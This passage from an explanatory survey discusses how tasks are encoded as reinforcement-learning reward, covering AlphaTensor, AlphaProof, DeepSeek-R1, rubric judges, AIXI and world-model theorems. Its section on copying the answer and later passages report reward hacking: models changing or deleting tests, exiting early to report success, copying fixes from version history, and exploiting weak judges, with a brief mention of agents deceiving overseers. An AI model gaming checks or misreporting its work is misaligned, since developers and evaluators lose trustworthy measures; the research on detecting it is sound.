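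A task's structure can have the same effect. In Lights Out, pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, and the player has to reach a target pattern. A 4 × 5 board has 1,048,576 patterns, as many as the lock has sequences. But the order of the presses doesn't matter, and pressing a switch twice has no effect. Someone who knows the rules can therefore find a solution by solving 20 linear equations, whereas a lock with an arbitrary combination has no such structure to learn.

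Most of the experiments use only one or two problem sizes, so they can't show how quickly difficulty grows with size. Training that works on a puzzle with ten branches might not work on one with a hundred. The language models in the zero-reward experiments were also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may solve the same problems easily and fail on others.

Five runs are also too few to reveal occasional failures. In Selvakumar's watch-repair experiment, 19 of the 20 runs of the new method finished within 1,221 episodes, but the other took 7,757. If one run in 20 is this slow, there is a 77% chance that a set of five runs will include none.

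## Evidence from systems trained on encoded problems

The previous experiments mostly used tasks chosen for studying reward. Other groups started with a problem they wanted to solve, encoded it as reward and trained a system on it. Their results show what an encoding can achieve with a large budget, and some groups also recorded how their encodings failed.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Suppose one 2 × 2 matrix has a₁ and a₂ in its top row and a₃ and a₄ in its bottom row, and another has b₁ to b₄ in the same places. Their product has the entries

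- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
- m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

Then c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. This uses more additions than before, but the entries can themselves be large matrices, which are much harder to multiply than to add. Cutting two 4 × 4 matrices into quarters and using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

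Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game and trained a system called AlphaTensor to play it. The state is a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers. For 2 × 2 matrices, it starts with a 1 wherever a product aᵢbⱼ belongs in cₖ, which makes eight 1s, and 0 everywhere else. Each move specifies one multiplication: which a's to combine, which b's to combine, and which c's to add the result to. The environment subtracts that multiplication's contribution from the tensor and gives a reward of −1. The game ends when every entry is 0. The moves then form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move, so the ordinary method has a return of −8 and Strassen's has −7.

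Suppose the player starts with m₃, which goes into c₂ and c₄. This removes the 1 for a₁b₂ in c₂ but adds unwanted entries for a₁b₄ in c₂ and for both products in c₄, so the tensor now has ten nonzero entries instead of eight. Starting with any of Strassen's other moves also raises the count, whereas every move of the ordinary method lowers it by one. An agent that judged its progress by counting nonzero entries would therefore prefer the slower method.

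A game that reaches its move limit ends with an additional penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of moves still needed. The player therefore never gets a higher return by leaving a game unfinished than by going on to finish it in the fewest possible moves.

If each coefficient is a whole number from −2 to 2, even the 2 × 2 game has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible moves at each step. Finding the moves that produce a given tensor is hard, but adding up random moves makes a new tensor whose solution is already known. Fawzi and colleagues trained AlphaTensor both to imitate such solutions and to play the real game. This worked much better than either kind of training alone, so the reward explains only part of the system's success.

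In 2022 AlphaTensor found several matrix multiplication algorithms that used fewer multiplications than the best known until then. One multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, using 47 multiplications instead of 49. Another multiplies a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix in ordinary arithmetic, using 76 instead of 80.

### The exponent is 9/4

Mathematicians also study how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 operations for n × n matrices, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in October 2026 that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and a proof in November that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to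 be 2.

OpenAI's October proof didn't construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) have since given explicit ones. Pass notes that his algorithm has no practical use because its constants are enormous.

AlphaTensor's game could not have settled this question, because a finished game shows that some number of multiplications is enough for one size of matrix, but not that fewer are impossible. The new theorem gives a weak bound for small matrices. It proves that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, so the bound for 4 × 4 matrices is only 12.

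### Proofs that a computer can check

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats proving a theorem as a game in Lean. The state consists of the facts available and the goals still to prove. An action is a *tactic*, a short command that can, for example, simplify a goal or split it into parts. Each tactic has a reward of −1, and the episode ends when Lean accepts the proof or the computing budget runs out.

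When a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, AlphaProof uses the lowest return among the parts instead of summing these rewards across them. Suppose one split leaves two parts that need four tactics each, and another leaves parts that need one and seven. Both proofs need eight more tactics, but the returns are −4 and −7. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the agent to split problems evenly. The rule is a practical example of the alternatives to summing that Tang and colleagues studied.

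AlphaProof learned from about 80 million formal problems. A language model had produced these by translating about one million problems written in ordinary language, usually in several versions each. The translation took more computation than the main reinforcement learning, about 100,000 TPU-days (days of computation on one of Google's AI chips) compared with about 80,000.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems. It trained for two or three extra days on each, practising on hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, many of them easier. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Easier variants help by giving it problems it can solve, as easier puzzles did in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment. AlphaProof and a separate system for geometry together scored 28 out of 42,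 one point short of a gold medal.

### What Lean guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, assuming that Lean's core checking program is sound. Hubert and colleagues ran every finished proof through Lean again and confirmed that each used only the three standard axioms. This check matters because their environment fills in unproved goals with placeholders, and a proof that still relied on one would not establish the statement.

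Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, a − b + b = a is true for all integers. But if a and b are natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is then 3, so the statement is false.

Such mistakes were common. Experts judged 60% of the translation model's versions of 50 Olympiad problems to be correct, with 81% correct in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. The mistakes did little harm in training, because AlphaProof can practise on any formal statement by trying to prove or disprove it. They would have been serious in the competition, where 60% accuracy would give about an 8% chance of translating all five problems correctly, if errors were independent. Experts therefore translated those problems by hand.

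Maier compared OpenAI's formal statement of the matrix multiplication theorem with its paper and found that the formal version covers only algorithms without division, while the paper also allows division. The mismatch is harmless because Strassen had shown in 1973 that, over infinite fields such as the real numbers, allowing division doesn't change the exponent.

An exact checker also doesn't make every subject equally easy to learn. On past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof eventually solved 76% in number theory but only 20% in combinatorics, with the same checker and reward. The poor translations in combinatorics may have given it less useful practice, or the subject may be harder for it.

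### Verifiable rewards for language models

Most language models reason in ordinary text, which Lean can't check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by checking only its final answers for correctness, not its reasoning. The state is the question plus the text so far, and an action adds the next token. When the answer is complete, a program scores it by comparing it with the known solution or, for a programming problem, by running the code on test cases. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

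R1-Zero generates 16 answers to each question, and GRPO, the training method described earlier, scores them relative to one another. This version also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes rare successes count for more. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format. If four are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores +3.87 and the others −0.26.

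Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded these behaviours directly.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning because the reward didn't penalise this. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, so the designers had to decide how much performance to give up for readability.

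DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long. By 2026, developers were using verifiable rewards to train agents to work on whole software projects and to operate a computer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual method for software. Developers find a bug that programmers have already fixed, restore the project to its state before the fix, and give the agent a description of the bug. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it.

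*UI-Mate* (2026) automates the construction of tasks on a computer screen. Each task has a starting state, an example of a completed state, and a checker, which is a program that must give the starting state a reward of 0 and the completed state a reward of 1. This requirement catches some bad checkers but not all. For example, if the task is to rename a report "final", a checker that only looks for a file called "final" meets the requirement, but it would also reward an agent that created an empty file with that name. *UI-Mate* therefore has a second stage that tests whether each checker matches the task's instruction.

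In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model answers multiple-choice questions about images from a car's cameras. The program that grades the answers checks the chosen option but not which images support it, so a model that chooses correctly may have guessed rather than used the right evidence.

### Rubrics and judges

No program can mark medical advice as simply right or wrong. One solution is to write a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each question and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 20,000 medical questions, and another on about 20,000 science questions. Stronger models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, based on a reference answer.

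In one version, an essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a particular mistake 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer meets all but the important one, the answer's reward is (1 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, or about 0.76. Another version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, worked better overall.

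Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and testing on 1,000 others:

| Reward in training | Score on HealthBench |
| --- | --- |
| Rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
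| Rating with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

*Compute as Teacher* (2025) similarly found that rubrics a model wrote for itself worked better than direct judging for all three models tested, and about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of them.

These results favour rubrics partly because HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics. In their main comparison, Gunjal and colleagues also used the same judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, for training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't depend on rubrics, the relative improvement over direct ratings was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

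Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, then had three leading models check the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they calculated how much of the credit for newly credited criteria all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini and medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to give credit for a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them.

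After training with the stronger judge, the model gave medical answers that the three checkers preferred to the original model's on 86% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out, so the model could earn more by writing more. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version only once and used models rather than people for the final comparison. They also call the link between the rubrics' weights and the worse answers a correlation, and haven't tested it by changing the weights.

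### Copying the answer

Verifiable rewards can fail even when a model's answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that they fail only when a model finds an answer that passes the check without being correct. But according to *Maco-RL* (2026), a model in training that was supposed to write part of a program found a finished copy in a folder left over from an earlier build, and copied the code into the right place. In a separate evaluation, a model found the official fix for a bug in the project's version history and used that. The copied code could be correct in both cases.

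Two runs can end with identical files even if the model worked out the code in one and copied it in the other. A reward that depends only on the final files must score both runs the same, just as a Markov reward must in the example of the robot circling an obstacle. A reward that also depends on the commands the model used could score them differently, so the objective was expressible. The developers chose the simpler fix of removing the old copies and the revealing history, which made the original reward sufficient.

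The tests weren't the problem either, since they were meant to detect working code. The reward was *wrongly written*, because the developers wanted the model to solve the problem itself and the reward didn't require that. Someone who only wanted the bug fixed might have been satisfied with a copied fix.

In other cases the reward is *badly measured*. *Coding or Cheating?* lists models that change or delete the tests, or make the program exit early and report success. The designer wanted working code and the reward was meant to depend on it, but the measurement was wrong. The failures in this section divide as follows:

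| Failure | Cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying finished code | Wrongly written | Remove the copies |
| Changing the tests | Badly measured | Protect and restore the tests |
| Mixing languages | Wrongly written | Reward a consistent language |
| Credit for half-met criteria | Badly measured | A stronger judge, which helps but doesn't eliminate the problem |
| Longer and less accurate medical answers | Wrongly written | Possibly more weight on what to avoid |

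All of these goals could be expressed as reward. However, a developer whose goal can't be expressed that way would probably choose a similar one that can, and the published results wouldn't show that anything had been lost.

Bad measurements can be impossible to detect from the training data. Suppose every accepted answer earns a reward of 1, whether or not it is correct, and a model's answers are 50% correct, 10% wrong but accepted, and 40% rejected. After more training, they are 40% correct, 55% wrong but accepted, and 5% rejected. The average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.95 while accuracy has fallen. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens and prove that the trainer generally can't detect it from what it sees, because accepted errors and correct answers earn the same reward. They propose auditing some of the answers separately and using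 the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, even when they audited only some of the answers.

### How much did the reward contribute?

Successful systems are much more likely to be published than failed ones, so AlphaTensor, AlphaProof and R1 don't show how often an encoding works. *Avalon-M1* (2026) is a rare record of what goes wrong. Its developers checked the environments before training, but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run. Some environments leaked the answer or the names of hidden tests. Others were broken, including 982 tasks that lacked a program they needed, so the 305 fixes are not a count of reward hacking.

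Much of the ability also comes from earlier training. R1-Zero could solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before it received any reward, and its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this training let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. AlphaProof was trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and trained to imitate human proofs, before it began to learn from reward.

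A higher score after training doesn't prove that the reward taught the model the task. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues in which language models improved substantially even with spurious rewards. To find out what a correct reward adds, an experimenter has to train the same starting model with the correct reward and with a random or wrong one, then compare the results.

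AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, probably in part because answers in these subjects are easy to check. But the subjects also have large amounts of written material to learn from, and the same checkers make progress easier to measure. Tasks without an exact checker can improve quickly too. In the last stage of R1's training, which added rewards for human preferences, its score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. R1 had already trained extensively in mathematics by then, which may have left less room for improvement on AIME. AlpacaEval uses a model as its judge, so some of the gain there may have come from learning to write answers that such judges score highly. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

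## What the encodings imply for the design of general agents

AlphaProof and R1 each learned one family of tasks from one kind of checker. A more ambitious plan is to build a single agent that maximises whatever reward it receives, in any environment. Even if designers can pose every task as a suitable reward, one agent may not be able to do them all, because the best policy may differ from task to task and the agent must do well without knowing in advance which task it faces. Hutter made the most precise attempt to define such an agent.

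### AIXI in one line

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives a one-line formula for a theoretical agent called AIXI. The agent lives for m steps, and at step k it chooses the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The parts are easiest to explain from right to left:

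- Each program q is a possible environment. Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far can contribute.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so a program that is 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
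- The alternating maxima and sums do the planning. The agent averages over what the environment might do at each future step, and assumes that it will itself choose the best action each time.

Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's history, one of 20 bits and one of 23. The shorter one has 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. In both, the left button always earns 1. The right button earns 0 in the shorter program and 3 in the longer one. With one step remaining, pressing right earns 1/3 on average, so AIXI presses left. With n steps remaining, it can press right once and then keep to the better button, for an expected total of 1/3 + (n − 1) × 11/9. This is more than n, the total from always pressing left, when n is above 4. AIXI therefore explores when it has enough time to use what it learns, although its formula contains no separate rule for exploration.

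Hutter claims that this theory solves the conceptual problems of AI and that "only" computational ones remain. In the same article, he concedes that nobody has yet found a convincing sense in which AIXI is optimal.

A general agent can be designed without a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function on histories, and its environments produce only observations. The proof that a best policy exists requires the utility function to be continuous, which is similar to the condition under which Yang and colleagues proved that objectives are learnable.

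### What a computable version costs

No program can carry out AIXI's calculation. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, lists three obstacles: some candidate programs run forever without producing their next output, there are infinitely many candidates, and the calculation uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits.

Some uncomputable quantities are limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though it can't detect when it has done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it can't guide practical work. The paper proves that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit computable.

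One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either would do, but a program that compares ever more digits can't distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference. The other reason is that the original definition of value counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations. Leike and Hutter change the definition so that it adds up value step by step, and they let the agent choose any action within ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable.

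Hutter also designed a version called AIXItl that runs in finite time. It considers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t computing steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. An overestimate could lead AIXItl to choose a poor action, so it first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate. Before each action, it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

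AIXItl takes time of the order of 2ˡ × t per action. For programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. The initial search through the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. The guarantee also covers only programs whose reward estimates can be justified by a proof. A program that acts very well has no influence on what AIXItl does if its high expected reward can't be proved.

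Katayama removes the limit on program length by writing the candidate environments in languages in which every program finishes. The agent can then calculate the value of each action to any precision. Random changes to the last digits of the prior probabilities make exact ties almost impossible, so the agent can also choose between actions. This makes the agent computable, but the amount of computation it needs is still a problem.

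Practical approximations give up much more. MC-AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues built in 2011, learned small games such as tic-tac-toe from experience. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) describes how MC-AIXI replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of context trees, which predict the next observation from the most recent ones, and plans by sampling possible futures.

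The same paper warns that a model trained on whole transcripts of actions and responses may not have learned what its own actions would cause. Suppose robots only tried doors they could see were unlocked, but the transcripts don't record whether doors were locked. A model that fits the transcripts perfectly would then predict that trying a door always opens it.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that brute-force versions of AIXI need computing power to grow very rapidly for linear gains in intelligence. In AIXItl, for example, each additional bit of program length doubles the computation.

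### Heaven and hell

Even with unlimited computing power, no agent would do well in every environment. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, the agent's first action fixes every later reward at 1 or 0, and the agent can't know beforehand which action leads to which reward. For any number of steps m, an agent that knows its environment earns a total of m, while one that chooses by tossing a coin earns m/2 on average.

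This isn't a flaw in AIXI, because no other agent could do better. One of two weaker standards Hutter considers is to count wrong decisions instead of lost reward. By that count, an agent in hell has made only one mistake, since nothing it does afterwards matters. This seems a fairer way to judge the agent, but it leaves out how much the mistake lost, which is what matters to a designer whose robot has driven off a cliff.

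The other is to consider a narrower class of environments. If some policy can approach the best average reward in every environment of a class, then so can an agent like AIXI whose mixture contains only that class. This result covers, for example, MDPs in which the agent can always get back to any state. It doesn't cover the class of all computable environments, because that class includes the heaven and hell environments.

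So an agent can't learn by trial and error which irreversible actions to avoid. It needs information before it acts, either from observations or from its designer's assumptions. AIXI's only built-in assumption is its preference for short programs. In the heaven-and-hell example, it chooses the action that leads to heaven in the shorter programs.

### Short in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. This makes little difference when predicting sequences, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in another. Changing the language therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this guarantee does not hold for AIXI.

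For any computable policy, such as standing still, an environment can behave normally while the agent follows the policy and pay 0 forever after the agent first deviates from it. In an ordinary programming language, this environment has a longer program than the same environment without the penalty. But a designer can define a language in which its program is very short, so that AIXI assigns it a very high probability.

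Suppose the agent gives this environment a probability of 99%, and rewards are scaled so that the best possible value is 1. Moving then has an expected value of at most 0.01. If standing still is worth 0.05, the agent stands still. It never finds out that it was wrong, because both possibilities predict the same observations for an agent that doesn't move. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. Ordinary programs need to be only about 7 bits longer in the bad language than in a normal one to produce such a prior.

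The same construction can make AIXI fail even at the simple task of predicting bits. If the prior gives enough weight to hell following any departure from a policy that gets one bit in three right, AIXI keeps to that policy and does worse than a coin toss. An AIXI that maximises only the next reward isn't affected, because it ignores any loss of later reward.

These results also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if it uses the same language as the measure. If AIXI uses a different language, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With a suitable language for the measure, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. It is also true of AIXI that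 no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, but Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the others.

Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural choices, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator from some reference language would still leave the reference language to be chosen.

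Making the agent explore more can overcome a bad prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that, in any computable environment, eventually does about as well on average as its current position allows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But more exploration makes traps more dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that Lattimore's agent must sometimes take actions that it knows will probably lose it a lot of reward. It could also meet its guarantee by entering "hell", a trap where every policy does equally well.

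### Schmidhuber's design

Schmidhuber starts from Hutter's premise but arrives at a design that engineers could build. He argues that because RL can express any computable task, a general agent's controller must be a general-purpose computer, able to run any program. It also needs memory, because an observation may become important after an unknown delay. A recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, meets both requirements in principle.

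The right program is hard to find because a network large enough to handle video has far too many possible settings for trial and error alone. Schmidhuber adds a second network, the world model, which learns to predict observations and rewards from the agent's entire history, including its failures. Prediction gives feedback at every step, even when rewards are rare. The controller learns and acts while the model is fixed, and then the model trains on the longer history. The model's score is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its errors, so memorising noise doesn't improve the score.

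The argument for this design uses Kolmogorov complexity. If the shortest program for a new task has 60 bits, but only 20 bits are needed once the agent can reuse parts of what it has already learned, a search through all programs has about a million candidates instead of 10¹⁸. Schmidhuber gives the example of a model that has learned to predict videos of people putting toys into boxes. A robot with different arms can't copy the movements, but the model already contains much of the information the robot needs about hands, toys and boxes.

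For this reason, he lets the controller send signals to any part of the model and learn which responses help, rather than use the model only as a simulator. Simulating every possible future one step at a time is slow, and people don't seem to plan that way.

The first half of the argument is about what a controller can represent. Training may not find the right program, so the gap between stating a task and learning it appears here too. The second half holds only if the model contains information about the new task and the controller can extract it quickly. In Ghugare and colleagues' experiments, repeating a block of calculations improved performance on several puzzles. This is some evidence for giving controllers more computation, but the experiments don't test the whole design.

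### Must a general agent contain a world model?

Schmidhuber recommends a world model because it speeds up learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can do without one and use the world itself as its model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can achieve enough different goals must have some form of world model.

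The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the door, then push it, then be in the next room", or a choice between two such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

To see how the proof works, suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.3 at each push, and we want to find this number by questioning a robot. We ask the robot to press button A or button B and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed A and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed B and the door opens more than k times. A perfect robot presses A when k is 30 or more and B when k is below 30. We can therefore learn that the probability is about 0.3 by asking about each k and noting which button the robot presses,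 without it ever having to push the door.

The same method works for every transition in the environment. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this limit on the model's error is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that falls 90% short of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if the goals are long enough. At a depth of 10,001, its error is at most 0.02. Rare events are an exception, because the limit can be larger than the probability itself. For a transition with probability 0.001, the limit at a depth of 101 is almost five times that probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

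Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. Even so, the recovered models had a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the state and doesn't choose at random, and that the transition probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observable environments and to agents that choose at random, and reduces the number of goals at which the agent must be competent. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below 1/2, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between A and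 B in the sticky door example succeeds exactly half the time, whatever the door's true probability. It therefore always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes environments like heaven and hell, where mistakes can't be undone and a model would be most valuable. The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes either. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's policy.

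Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They are right about what the agent must learn, but their theorem doesn't imply that designers should give it a separate model. The agent's knowledge of its environment may be spread through the policy, and the agent may never use it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can implicitly contain one. The theorem supports Schmidhuber's view that a general agent must know how its world works, but experiments are needed to determine whether two networks learn this better than one.

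### Is reward enough?

Hutter and Schmidhuber each specify how to build a general agent. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that the main ingredient is the reward itself. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward. They suggest that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities don't each need their own objective, because an agent will need them all to maximise reward in a sufficiently rich environment.

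Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To maximise this reward, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools or even found a company. Almost any other reward would require similar abilities in a world as complex as ours, but the pebble reward would require almost none of them in an empty room with one pebble. The hypothesis therefore depends as much on the environment as on the reward. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need to learn such abilities.

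Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward may explain much of intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, whose relative importance changes with circumstances. A weighted sum of several rewards also rules out some reasonable compromises between them, as the earlier examples showed.

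They add that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster when priorities change. Suppose a robot has tried two ways of working. The fast way makes 20 parts and uses 12 units of energy, and the slow way makes 14 parts and uses 5. If a part is worth 1 and a unit of energy costs 0.5, the fast way totals 14 and the slow way 11.5, so the fast way is better. If the price of energy then doubles, the totals become 8 and 9. A robot that recorded parts and energy separately can switch to the slow way immediately, but one that recorded only the totals has to try both ways again.

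Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They regard multiple objectives as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem also solves its special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry.

The best defence of scalar reward is that an agent can observe many quantities without being rewarded for each of them. The robot can observe the parts, the energy and the current price, which is all it needs to adapt. It must still choose one way of working, which requires combining these quantities. A single score can do this if Alice's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Scalar reward fails for goals that violate the axioms, such as a limit on an average or an absolute priority for safety.

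An agent could also develop several internal rewards by itself. Evolution selected only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with many drives. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen in a machine, but think it more practical to build in several objectives from the start. That is good engineering advice, but by accepting the possibility they concede most of the hypothesis, which is about what a single reward could produce, not the easiest way to produce it.

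Vamplew and colleagues' other main concern is safety. An agent that would do anything for pebbles resembles Bostrom's paper-clip maker. They argue that separate objectives would let people see which trade-off led to a bad decision and adjust it. They acknowledge this might not be enough for an agent far more intelligent than its overseers, since it might deceive them. Separate objectives can be wrong or incomplete, just as a single one can.

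### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI trained on human data is approaching the limits of that data, and that future agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. They think these agents' rewards should come from measurable effects in the world rather than from people judging actions before seeing their effects.

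In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to help them get fitter. A neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and it can change the combination if the user seems dissatisfied. This partly answers the paper-clip problem, because people could correct the reward before the agent did much damage. It is also closer to Vamplew and colleagues' position, since the agent has many signals and an adjustable way to combine them. But the agent's designers have to decide what counts as dissatisfaction and who may express it.

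In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later in 2025, Sutton argued that language models trained to predict text have no real goal, because nothing in the world makes their answers right or wrong. This is less true of models that are then trained on verifiable rewards, although those rewards mostly come from checkers rather than the wider world.

A reward based on measurements can still be measured badly. A step counter also counts steps when someone shakes it.

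### The reward and the agent's own goal

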